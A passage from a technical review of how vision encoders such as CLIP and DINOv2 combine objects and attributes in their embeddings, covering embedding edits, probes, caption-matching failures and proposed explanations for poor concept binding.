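| CLIP large, CLEVR-2D | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.36 |
| DINOv2, CLEVR-2D | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.29 |
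| CLIP base, PUG:SPARE | 0.86 / 0.94 / – | – | 0.94 / 0.95 / – | – |
| CLIP large, PUG:SPARE | 0.58 / 0.74 / – | – | 0.96 / 0.96 / – | – |
| DINOv2, PUG:SPARE | 0.48 / 0.76 / – | – | 0.97 / 0.97 / – | – |

Edits on CLEVR and CLEVR-2D nearly always work when the objects have nothing in common. CLIP's score of 0.97 on CLEVR with vectors from single-object pictures is the most convincing result. It is good evidence for level one of the hypothesis because the vectors weren't fitted to the scenes being edited.

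The single-object vectors score lower with probes, at 0.86 on CLEVR and 0.69 on captions, possibly because these vectors are too long. If a two-object scene lies halfway between its objects' single-object embeddings, each object contributes only half of its single-object vector. The edit then subtracts twice the old object's contribution and makes the new object twice as strong as the unchanged one. A probe may then score an absent object that resembles the new one above the unchanged object, even if the target is still the nearest scene.

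Results are weaker on PUG:SPARE, which also has many more scenes to choose from than CLEVR and CLEVR-2D. DINOv2's retrieval score is 0.48 with vectors that ignore position and 0.76 with position-specific ones, and the large CLIP improves from 0.58 to 0.74. Uselis and colleagues conclude from their edits that "positional effects are limited", which is true of CLIP on CLEVR and CLEVR-2D but not on PUG:SPARE.

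The large CLIP is harder to edit than the base one. It does worse on PUG:SPARE, and much worse on CLEVR when the objects share a property (0.10 against the base model's 0.38), although its probing scores are slightly higher in both cases.

The table in the paper's main text includes only edits where no property is shared, and the rest are in an appendix. This makes editing look more reliable than it is, because 240 of the 576 CLEVR scenes have a shared property. With vectors that ignore position, weighting all scenes equally would give retrieval scores of about 0.74 for base CLIP, 0.61 for large CLIP and 0.64 for DINOv2.

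### What a useless edit would score

Random vectors did surprisingly well when the task was to find a scene from the sum of its object vectors, because the scene's own embedding was part of both averages. But if every scene had an unrelated random vector as its embedding, an edit would almost always retrieve the original scene instead of the target, because z would consist mostly of f(s) and the target would contribute only through its small share in the average for o₁′. A retrieval score near 1 on edits therefore requires structure in the embeddings.

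However, that structure need not come from training. In pictures where the objects keep their places and don't overlap, replacing the average pixels of a red cube with those of a green cube already produces nearly the right picture. An untrained network might preserve some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues don't report results from an untrained network for any of their edits, so it is unclear how much of CLIP's success on CLEVR is due to training. On PUG:SPARE, an untrained network would probably do much worse than CLIP, as it did when retrieving scenes from sums of object vectors.

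### When the objects share a property

Retrieval falls sharply when the two objects share a colour or shape. Uselis and colleagues suggest that interference is the cause. Objects that share a property have overlapping vectors, which would make it harder to remove one without affecting the other.

The interference must arise because the encoder departs from additivity when a property occurs twice. Overlap between the object vectors can't cause it on its own. If the embedding of a red cube beside a red sphere were exactly u(red cube) + u(red sphere) plus the mean, subtracting u(red cube) would leave the sphere's vector intact, however similar the two vectors are. The error formula contains only residuals and no products of object vectors.

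It might, for example, represent little more than which colours and shapes are present, so that a second red object adds no further red. The red cube and red sphere would then have the embedding

f̄ + u(red) + u(cube) + u(sphere).

Replacing the red cube with a blue one subtracts u(red) + u(cube) and adds u(blue) + u(cube), which gives

f̄ + u(blue) + u(cube) + u(sphere).

This is exactly the embedding of a blue cube beside a blue sphere. The edit has removed the only red there was, although the sphere still needed it. (Averaging would make the vectors somewhat too short in such an encoder, but the edit would still fail in this way.)

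This account fits another of the paper's findings. Uselis and colleagues also varied the strength k of the edit in

z = f(s) − k u(o₁) + k u(o₁′).

Setting k to 0 leaves the scene embedding unchanged. In an exactly additive encoder, z would be halfway between the original and the target at k = 0.5. In most settings, performance improved as k increased and then levelled off, but smaller values of k were often best when the objects shared a property.

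The presence-only encoder behaves the same way. At half strength, its edited embedding contains half of u(red) and half of u(blue). If the concept vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, the embedding's cosine similarity after centring is 0.95 to the target and 0.91 to the scenes with two red or two blue objects. At full strength, the similarity is 0.87 to the target and 1 to the scene with two blue objects.

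It can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because only edits that change the shared property should fail. Turning the red cube beside a red sphere into a red cylinder subtracts red and adds it back, so that edit should succeed. Of the 240 CLEVR scenes with a shared property, 168 share only a shape, 48 share only a colour, and 24 contain the same object twice. If the edits changed colour and shape equally often, 55% of them would change a shared property and the other 45% should succeed. This failure rate could nearly account for the base CLIP's score of 0.38 on CLEVR, but not for the large CLIP's 0.10 or for the scores of about 0.14 on CLEVR-2D. Uselis and colleagues don't say how they chose which property to change, and this objection no longer applies if they always changed the shared one.

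Mirror images may cause some of the remaining failures, because the retrieval test requires the right object in the right place. A scene with a green cube and a blue sphere differs from its mirror image in both shape and colour at each position, but a scene with a green cube and a blue cube differs only in colour, so it is easier to confuse with its mirror image.

Anyone with the embeddings could check these explanations by looking at which scenes the failed edits retrieve. Scenes in which both objects have changed colour would point to the missing red as the cause, and scenes with the right objects in the wrong order would point to the mirror images. One could also edit two scenes into the same target, for example by turning both a red cube beside a red sphere and a green cube beside a red sphere into a blue cube beside a red sphere. Both edits would have the same target and competitors,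 so any difference in success must come from the residuals of the original scenes.

### Edits of more natural images

Uselis and colleagues also edited the embeddings of their 625 generated product photos. In 68% of cases, the edited embedding was closer to the target scene's embedding than to any of the others. The rate for sums of two object vectors was lower, at 54%, even though an edit's error contains two residuals and a sum's error contains only one. Either the residuals of similar scenes partly cancel, or the edits involved easier scenes. The objects share a type or a pattern in 225 of the 625 scenes, and they don't say whether the 68% includes these scenes.

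When the only candidates were the original scene and the target, the edited embedding was closer to the target in 95% of cases. The right baseline is 0%, because an edit that changed nothing would always be closest to the original. The 95% is therefore more impressive than it looks next to the 50% chance rate that Uselis and colleagues give. The test is still easy, since the edit only has to move the embedding more than halfway from the original to the target.

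### Why the edit needs whole objects

The edit swaps one whole object vector for another. Adding a purple cylinder requires an average over pictures that contain purple cylinders, so the method can't add an object that nobody has photographed or rendered. For everyday photographs, the method would need a separate average for every combination of properties.

Level two of the hypothesis offers an apparent shortcut. If object vectors are sums of concept vectors, one can change a red cube to blue by adding u(blue) − u(red), without ever having seen a blue cube. But in a scene with a red cube and a red sphere, this is also the edit that turns the sphere blue. Both edits give

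f(s) + u(blue) − u(red),

although one should lead to a blue cube beside a red sphere and the other to a red cube beside a blue sphere. A single vector can't be the right answer to both. The object vectors avoid this because u(blue cube) − u(red cube) also contains the change in the interaction between colour and shape, which is different for cubes and spheres. Position-specific concept vectors could instead specify that the object on the left should change, provided one knows where it is.

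The successful edits are therefore evidence that scene embeddings split into object vectors. Uselis and colleagues didn't test whether concept vectors can be used to recolour an object.

### What counts as a meaningful counterfactual

Uselis and colleagues say that exchanging an object should produce "a meaningful counterfactual representation", and they judge this by retrieval and probing, which can give different results. For DINOv2 on CLEVR scenes with a shared property, a probe finds both target objects in 95% of the edited embeddings, but the nearest scene is correct for only 30%. Whether the edits worked depends on the application, since a classifier could use the edited embeddings but an image search would mostly return the wrong picture.

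Image search was the original purpose of such arithmetic. Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, took the embedding of a photograph and added a step computed from words:

z = f(photograph) + λ [g("dog") − g("cat")],

where g is the text encoder and λ sets the strength. Given a cat on the grass, the search should return a dog on the grass. They built a test called SIMAT from 5,989 cropped photographs of people and animals, with 17,996 requests to change the subject, the object or the relation between them. An image-text model called OSCAR judged whether the retrieved photograph matched the intended caption.

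CLIP scored 15.9% at λ = 1 and 35.4% at λ = 3, far below its scores for exchanging object vectors in scenes whose objects share nothing. The photographs are more varied than CLEVR scenes, and the step comes from text, so it may not match the corresponding step between images. Adding small linear layers to CLIP and training them on captioned photographs raised the score at λ = 1 to 48.2%. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports an improvement from better alignment between image and text embeddings. CLIP scored 36.0% when fine-tuned with its usual objective, and up to about 42.5%, a relative gain of 18%, with objectives that reduced the separation between the two kinds of embedding.

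Couairon and colleagues excluded the original photograph from the retrieval candidates. This makes the task easier, because an edit can count as a success even if the edited embedding is still closest to the original. Uselis and colleagues' retrieval test does not exclude the original.

SIMAT's retrieval score measures whether the requested change happened, but it captures little of what should have stayed the same. The best score, 65.9%, came from searching with the target caption alone, without the original photograph. Such a search can preserve the background or the animal's pose only by luck. In CLEVR, the target scene's label includes the unchanged object, so ignoring the original wouldn't work.

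An edited vector can retrieve the right picture without resembling the embedding of a real one, since some candidate is always the nearest. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance from each edited vector to its tenth-nearest image embedding, then scores how clearly these distances separate the edited vectors from real images. Lower scores are better. In the paper's example, adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby picture should retrieve a picture of a sapphire.

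Ordinary addition scored 0.86 to 0.99 across six encoders, so the edited vectors were easy to tell from real image embeddings. Dhimoïla and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of these directions are active only for texts or only for images. Removing them from the text vector before adding it lowered the scores to between 0.61 and 0.77. The two kinds of edit retrieved about equally well on FashionIQ, a benchmark for searching clothing photographs with requested changes, so retrieval alone would not have revealed that ordinary addition produces less realistic embeddings.

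Part of the drift was to be expected, because the researchers added the embedding of a whole instruction, and text embeddings occupy a different region from image embeddings. Object vectors averaged from images shouldn't cause this problem. They could still move the result away from real embeddings in other ways, especially in strong edits, and Uselis and colleagues report no test for this. Even if the result resembled a real embedding, that wouldn't show that the edit worked, since the unedited original is itself a real embedding.

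Probes are even more tolerant because they depend on only a few directions. If a probe's score for a green cube increases along the direction of the edit, a stronger edit keeps increasing it, even when the result is far from any real embedding. A correct probe reading shows that a linear classifier would classify the edited embedding as intended, but it doesn't test the rest of the vector.

One can also inspect an edited vector by generating an image from it. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi and colleagues did this for sums of concept vectors, using a version of Stable Diffusion that generates images from CLIP image embeddings. Multiplying a property's vector by a factor from 0 to 2.5 changed how strongly the property appeared. For example, a pizza looked more burnt as the factor increased. Other results were less successful, such as the sum of "dog" and "forest", which produced something close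 to a bear.

They also generated 500 pictures from 100 combinations that were absent from the data used to estimate the vectors, and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its description. The average score was 0.68 for shoes (UT-Zappos) and 0.58 for everyday objects (MIT-States), compared with 0.62 and 0.55 for pictures generated from text in the ordinary way. These differences are smaller than the spread among individual scores. The test is also somewhat circular, because the generator starts from a CLIP embedding and CLIP also scores the result.

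Generated pictures can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for, such as the bear. But an image generator tends to produce a plausible picture from any vector, so a good picture doesn't prove that the vector was close to a real embedding. The generator also adds details that the embedding doesn't determine. Berasi and colleagues built their embeddings from scratch, whereas Uselis and colleagues changed one object in an existing scene and report no pictures generated from the results.

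None of these tests compares the edited embedding with that of the exact counterfactual, which is the same picture with one object changed. The target in the retrieval test is a separate picture, where the objects may be in slightly different places. The original's residual includes the effects of such details, and the error formula counts these effects as error even though a counterfactual should keep them. With rendered images, one can easily make the exact counterfactual by changing the cube from red to green in the original scene and rendering it again, then measure the distance between the new picture's embedding and z. Any remaining distance would come from interactions between the objects, or from the cube's contribution depending on its size and position.

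## Why sums of concepts cannot say which property belongs to which object

Swapping the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere gives a blue cube and a red sphere. The two scenes contain the same four concept values, so if embeddings consisted only of concept vectors, both would have the embedding

f̄ + u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere).

No classifier could tell the scenes apart, because it would get the same input for both. An encoder binds concepts if its embeddings also show which colour goes with which shape.

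Position-specific concept vectors avoid the exact tie, since red on the left and red on the right then have different vectors. They still don't allow a linear probe to find the cube's colour. Let g be the probe's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". It should be positive for the first two of these scenes and negative for the last two:

- red cube on the left, blue sphere on the right
- blue sphere on the left, red cube on the right
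- blue cube on the left, red sphere on the right
- red sphere on the left, blue cube on the right

If an embedding is a sum of position-specific concept vectors, g is a constant plus one number for each concept value present in each position. Together, the first two scenes contain red, blue, cube and sphere once each on the left and once each on the right, and so do the last two. The total of g is therefore the same for both pairs, so the probe must get at least one of the four scenes wrong.

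### How object vectors keep the pairing

If each object has a vector of its own, the embeddings of the two original scenes differ by

u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) − u(blue cube) − u(red sphere).

This is four times the interaction between colour and shape in the earlier example with four pictures. There, the red cube and the blue sphere add up to (4, 6), and the blue cube and the red sphere add up to (4, 4), a difference of (0, 2). The difference would be zero only if the four object vectors formed a parallelogram, as level two of the hypothesis requires. The difference between the two scenes shrinks as the vectors come closer to meeting that requirement.

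A linear probe can use even a small difference. Suppose the 24 object vectors of CLEVR are linearly independent. Then each object has a list of weights that gives its own vector a score of 1 and the other 23 a score of 0. Applied to the sum of two different object vectors, these weights give 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it isn't. Even random object vectors would work, as long as they were linearly independent. This is how probes can recover objects from CLIP's embeddings even though concept sums account for most of the variance, and why they still can after the concept vectors are subtracted.

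### Probes find the pairing, but captions don't

CLIP often confuses such scenes when it matches images to captions. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on rendered images of two objects, with five candidate labels per image, such as "yellow sphere". One label was correct, two combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other, and two were random. CLIP chose the correct label for 27.0%, 7.2% and 31.4% of the images in three sets with different target objects. On images of a single object, it scored between 92% and 98%.

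Random guessing would score 20%. A model that recognises concepts without binding them would score about 33%, because it could usually reject the random labels but would have to guess among the other three. Two of CLIP's scores are close to 33%. The 7.2% score comes from a set with only two target objects, a brown cube and a green cylinder, so it may reflect a preference for particular labels. Fine-tuning CLIP on 14 of the objects raised its accuracy on them to 86.9%, but its accuracy on the eight objects in the last set fell to 0.25%. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to reject labels that were never correct in training.

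Koishigarina and colleagues used a simpler test, in which CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, where chance is 50%. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour or texture of one kind of object, such as the cube, from either image or caption embeddings alone. On test scenes, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for captions.

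They compare these scores with 12% for guessing among eight colours, but the better baseline is a model that identifies which colours are present and picks one of them at random for the cube. This model would score 50% on PUG:SPARE and about 56% on CLEVR, where an eighth of the scenes have two objects of the same colour. CLIP also scores far above this baseline.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on the encoders' embeddings scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. Both scores are lower than CLIP's but higher than a pure sum of concepts would allow, so an encoder can keep some information about which attribute belongs to which object without being trained to.

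In another experiment, the images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while matching the images to captions did no better than chance. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because a sum of concept vectors that counts repeated properties would be enough to solve the task. Without the red sphere, there are as many spheres as green objects, and with it, spheres outnumber green objects by one.

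### Why both results can be true

Let a and a′ be the embeddings of two pictures that differ only in which colour goes with which shape, and t and t′ the embeddings of their captions, all of length 1. Write

D = a − a′, E = t − t′ and m = (a + a′)/2.

A probe on images needs only D to be nonzero, and a probe on captions needs only E to be nonzero. CLIP chooses the right caption for the first picture if a · E > 0 and for the second if a′ · E < 0. Since a = m + D/2 and a′ = m − D/2, both choices are right exactly when

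½ D · E > |m · E|.

The change in the image embedding therefore has to point in roughly the same direction as the change in the caption embedding, and strongly enough to outweigh any general preference for one of the captions. If the two changes are at right angles, CLIP picks the same caption for both pictures and is right half the time. So CLIP can perform at chance even when its image and text encoders both represent the pairing perfectly.

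Koishigarina and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in the probes' weights. The cosine similarity between the weights for images and those for captions was 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE.

### A linear repair

If the pairing is present but points in different directions, a linear map might line the directions up. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its caption embeddings by a square matrix A, so that the score of an image and a caption became

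f(image) · A g(caption).

Training A to prefer correct captions to swapped ones raised accuracy at choosing between two captions on test scenes from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. Fine-tuning all of CLIP's 428 million parameters, compared with only 590,000 in A, gave 100%. The similarity between the probes' weights rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

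The method also helps with photographs. On the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark where the wrong captions swap words, a matrix trained on COCO captions raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. Fine-tuning CLIP on similar swapped captions gave 75%. One drawback was slightly lower accuracy in classifying single objects.

The repair shows that the information was there, but not that images and captions follow a common rule for combining concepts. PUG:SPARE has only 96 objects, and a 768 × 768 matrix has enough parameters to map each object's caption vector to its image vector separately. A matrix that learned the objects this way may not work for an unseen combination, such as a green giraffe. The test scenes contained new pairs of objects, but Koishigarina and colleagues say they tested only binding, whereas Lewis and colleagues also tested generalisation to unseen combinations.

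Some mismatches between images and text aren't binding failures, and a single matrix doesn't remove them all. In *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026) used seven models from the CLIP and SigLIP families to search rendered images of single objects for a given shape, hue or pattern. They scored the searches by mean average precision, which is 1 if all matching images rank above all others. A single matrix for all concepts raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.682, and a separate matrix for each concept raised it to 0.716, although both made searches for hues worse. The score reached 0.806 when they also shifted the text embedding of each concept value in a direction estimated from images of that value.

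*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay et al., 2026) found that newer models still have trouble with longer descriptions. It compared success on a whole caption with success on all its parts tested separately. For captions with objects and attributes, success on the whole caption was lower by 12.7 percentage points for SigLIP 2 and 11.9 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, but by only 0.9 for PE-CLIP. The wrong captions named something absent from the picture, such as a chair instead of a sofa, so a sum of concepts could in principle reject them, and errors on this test are not necessarily binding errors.

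### Predicting embeddings from concept labels

Uselis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how CLIP's encoders combine concepts. An encoder might build the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube" by a simple rule that also covers combinations absent from its training data, or it might have a separate, arbitrary vector for each object. They argue that two encoders are more likely to produce matching vectors for new objects if both have learned a simple rule, and that CLIP's encoders have not learned one.

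To test this, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its concept values. The list specifies which values belong to the first object and which to the second. They set aside some objects, trained the network on scenes made from the rest, and tested it on scenes in which both objects were new. Linear probes trained on real embeddings then tried to read the concepts and objects from the predicted ones. Uselis and colleagues also tried two methods based on decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. The best accuracies were:

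| Encoder | Neural network: objects / concepts | XGBoost: objects / concepts | Random forest: objects / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.17 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.75 |
| DINOv2, images | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| CLIP, captions | 0.21 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.90 |

The predicted embeddings nearly always contain the right concepts but rarely the right objects. If a probe detects red, blue, cube and sphere but not how they are paired, four objects are possible, and a random ranking puts the two correct ones on top one time in six, or 0.17. The neural network also scores 0.17 on CLIP's images, which gives no sign that it predicted any of the pairing. The scores are also optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best network settings by accuracy on the test objects.

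The small number of objects may contribute to the failure. Training on 90% of the objects provides only about 21 examples of how a colour and a shape combine in CLEVR, and about 86 of how a colour and an animal combine in PUG:SPARE. Even a fairly simple rule could be hard to learn from so few examples. One could check this by running the same test, with equally few objects, on an encoder known to follow a simple rule.

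### Encoders that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues also trained encoders from scratch to see whether the failure is unavoidable. As in CLIP, separate transformers encoded scenes and queries, and cosine similarity determined how well a query matched a scene. A query was a single concept value or a whole object. Scenes were lists of symbols for one or two objects, rather than images, with markers at the start and end of each object. They varied the number of concepts, the number of values per concept, and the share of all possible objects that appeared in training, which they call coverage. None of the objects in the test scenes had appeared in training.

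The encoders learned to recognise concepts early, but binding needed more coverage. With 400 possible objects, accuracy on new objects became high only at about 50% coverage. With 2,500 or more, binding started to generalise at about 30%. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect between 30% and 40% coverage.

The largest setting is easier in one respect. Its objects have three concepts with 50 values each, so any two values of different concepts, such as a colour and a shape, occur together in 50 objects. At 30% coverage, about 15 of these are in the training set. Every pair of values in a test object has therefore almost certainly appeared in training, and only the combination of all three is new. In the setting with 2,500 objects, which have two concepts with 50 values each, every test object is a pair that did not appear in training. The encoder's success in that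 setting is stronger evidence that it can bind new combinations.

When Uselis and colleagues repeated the prediction test on encoders that generalised, even small networks could predict the embeddings of scenes with new objects well enough for probes to recognise the objects. The results were similar for encoders trained on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, including noisy pictures in which the squares overlapped.

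### Sums and products

What kind of rule do these encoders follow? Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas for scenes of two objects with two concepts each. For a red cube followed by a blue sphere, the additive formula is the familiar

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere).

The second formula adds a product for each object:

additive sum + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(cube) + v₂(blue) ⊙ v₂(sphere).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the subscripts show whether a vector belongs to the first or second object. The third formula has a single product of all four:

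additive sum + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(cube) ⊙ v₂(blue) ⊙ v₂(sphere).

A single entry shows why products help. Let v be 1 for red and cube and −1 for blue and sphere, in both positions. In the second formula, the products add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for a red cube and a blue sphere, and to (−1) + (−1) = −2 for a blue cube and a red sphere. The formula can also build a vector for an object that never occurred in training, as long as its colour and shape each occurred in other objects.

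Without the subscripts in the third formula, swapping the colours would only reorder the factors, and the product would stay the same.

All three formulas predicted concepts well in the new encoders, but the additive one failed on objects. Both product formulas did much better on new objects, and the single product of all four vectors did best, especially with many possible objects. On CLIP and DINOv2, this formula recovered the concepts, but its object accuracy stayed near zero.

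The success of the third formula raises a question about level one of the hypothesis, because the formula's product can depend on both objects at once, and the scene embedding is then not a sum of object vectors. The product need not depend on both, since in any entry where v₂ is always 1 it depends only on the first object. Uselis and colleagues don't report how well sums of object vectors fit these encoders' embeddings, so the encoders that bind best may be less additive over objects than CLIP is.

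They also fitted the third formula to about 500 encoders trained with different settings. The better an encoder recognised new objects, the better probes could recognise objects in the embeddings the formula predicted. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because no formula fitted to an encoder's real embeddings can recover a pairing they don't contain. Encoders that did generalise were usually well described by products, which is the more informative finding.

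Products in the text encoder alone are not enough. Lewis and colleagues had already trained word vectors that combine by entrywise multiplication to match CLIP's fixed image embeddings. This model scored 86.7% on the 14 training objects but 0.1% on the eight objects in the last set. It may have had too few objects to learn from, or CLIP's image embeddings may lack a matching product structure.

### Does complexity explain CLIP's failure?

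Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for combining concepts is too complex for its image and text encoders to learn in the same way. They acknowledge that "complex" means hard to predict with the methods they tried. A different kind of predictor might find a rule that these methods did not.

The encoders trained from scratch differ from CLIP in other ways besides the complexity of their rule. Their input already marks which concepts belong together, except in the experiments with pictures. More importantly, their training queries included objects made by swapping properties between the two objects in a scene, so the encoders had to learn which properties belonged to which object to do well. CLIP's training rarely requires this, because a batch that contains a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is unlikely to also contain a caption about a blue cube and a red sphere. The experiments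 show that encoders with a single output vector can learn to bind, but not which of these differences made this possible.

The link between complexity and poor caption matching is inferred, because Uselis and colleagues didn't test whether simplifying CLIP's rule improved its matching. The argument is also mainly about unseen objects, whereas CLIP mixes up pairings of everyday colours and shapes that were very likely in its training data. Two encoders with complicated rules can still produce matching embeddings for familiar objects if they are trained to, as the fine-tuned CLIP shows.

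### Training data and incentives

Koishigarina and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that CLIP had no reason to align the pairing of properties with objects, since an encoder can do well on its training task by treating captions as unordered collections of words. Uselis and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, which attributes the problem to common characteristics of the training data.

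The success of training with swapped captions fits this account well. It also fits Uselis and colleagues' explanation, since the lack of such captions in training could be why CLIP never learned a simple common rule. However, incentives from matching images with captions can't explain why DINOv2's embeddings were just as hard to predict, because DINOv2 learned without captions.

### Is the problem inherent in cosine matching?

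*Is CLIP ideal?* makes the stronger claim that an embedding space with cosine similarity can't both represent objects and attributes properly and distinguish which attribute belongs to which object. Its proof treats changing an object's attribute as a small shift in the object's image embedding. If an attribute's text vector is equally similar to both objects, it has the same weight in both embeddings, so swapping the objects' attributes leaves the combined embedding unchanged.

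This is essentially the derivation at the start of the section, with the same weakness, since it leaves out any interaction between attribute and object. A small shift can still contain one. Suppose every concept value has a vector u and every object has an extra vector w, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The query for a red cube is u(red) + u(cube) + w(red cube), and a scene's embedding is the sum of the queries for its objects. For a red cube beside a blue sphere, the dot products with the queries are:

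| Query | Score |
|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere | 3 |
| red sphere, blue cube | 2 |
| green cube | 1 |
| green cylinder | 0 |

All object queries have the same length, so cosine similarity gives the same ranking. A query for "red" alone scores 1 and a query for "green" scores 0, so the same space supports queries for both concepts and objects. This example needs a separate vector for every object, but the encoders trained from scratch also recognised both concepts and objects with cosine similarity, even for objects they had never seen. Cosine matching therefore does not require a trade-off between recognising concepts and recognising objects, although CLIP's usual training may still lead to one.

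### Binding in image patches

An image encoder's patch embeddings might also contain information about objects that only partly reaches the final vector. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the embeddings of two patches whether the patches show the same object. The probes were reliable using only a few dimensions of the embeddings, and they worked especially well on DINOv2.

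An encoder can represent that two patches belong together without having a vector for a red cube. Suppose each patch embedding is the sum of a colour, a shape and a tag for its object. Averaging all patches then adds up the colours, shapes and tags separately, which loses the pairing. The pairing survives if the encoder combines colour and shape within each patch before averaging. Probes can recover the pairing from the final vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, so these encoders evidently preserve at least some of it. But DINOv2 had the lowest object score of the three when the neural network predicted embeddings from concept labels, so strong binding between patches doesn't guarantee a simple rule for the final vector. Li and colleagues say that they studied only patches and didn't show that this form of binding improves performance on other tasks.

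*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that, in both DINO and CLIP, probes are less likely to classify two patches of the same object as belonging together the further apart the patches are. The probability falls roughly exponentially with distance and levels off above zero, so binding is weaker in large objects. The probes also separate two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes, so a red cube beside a blue cube may be harder for them than a red cube beside a blue sphere.
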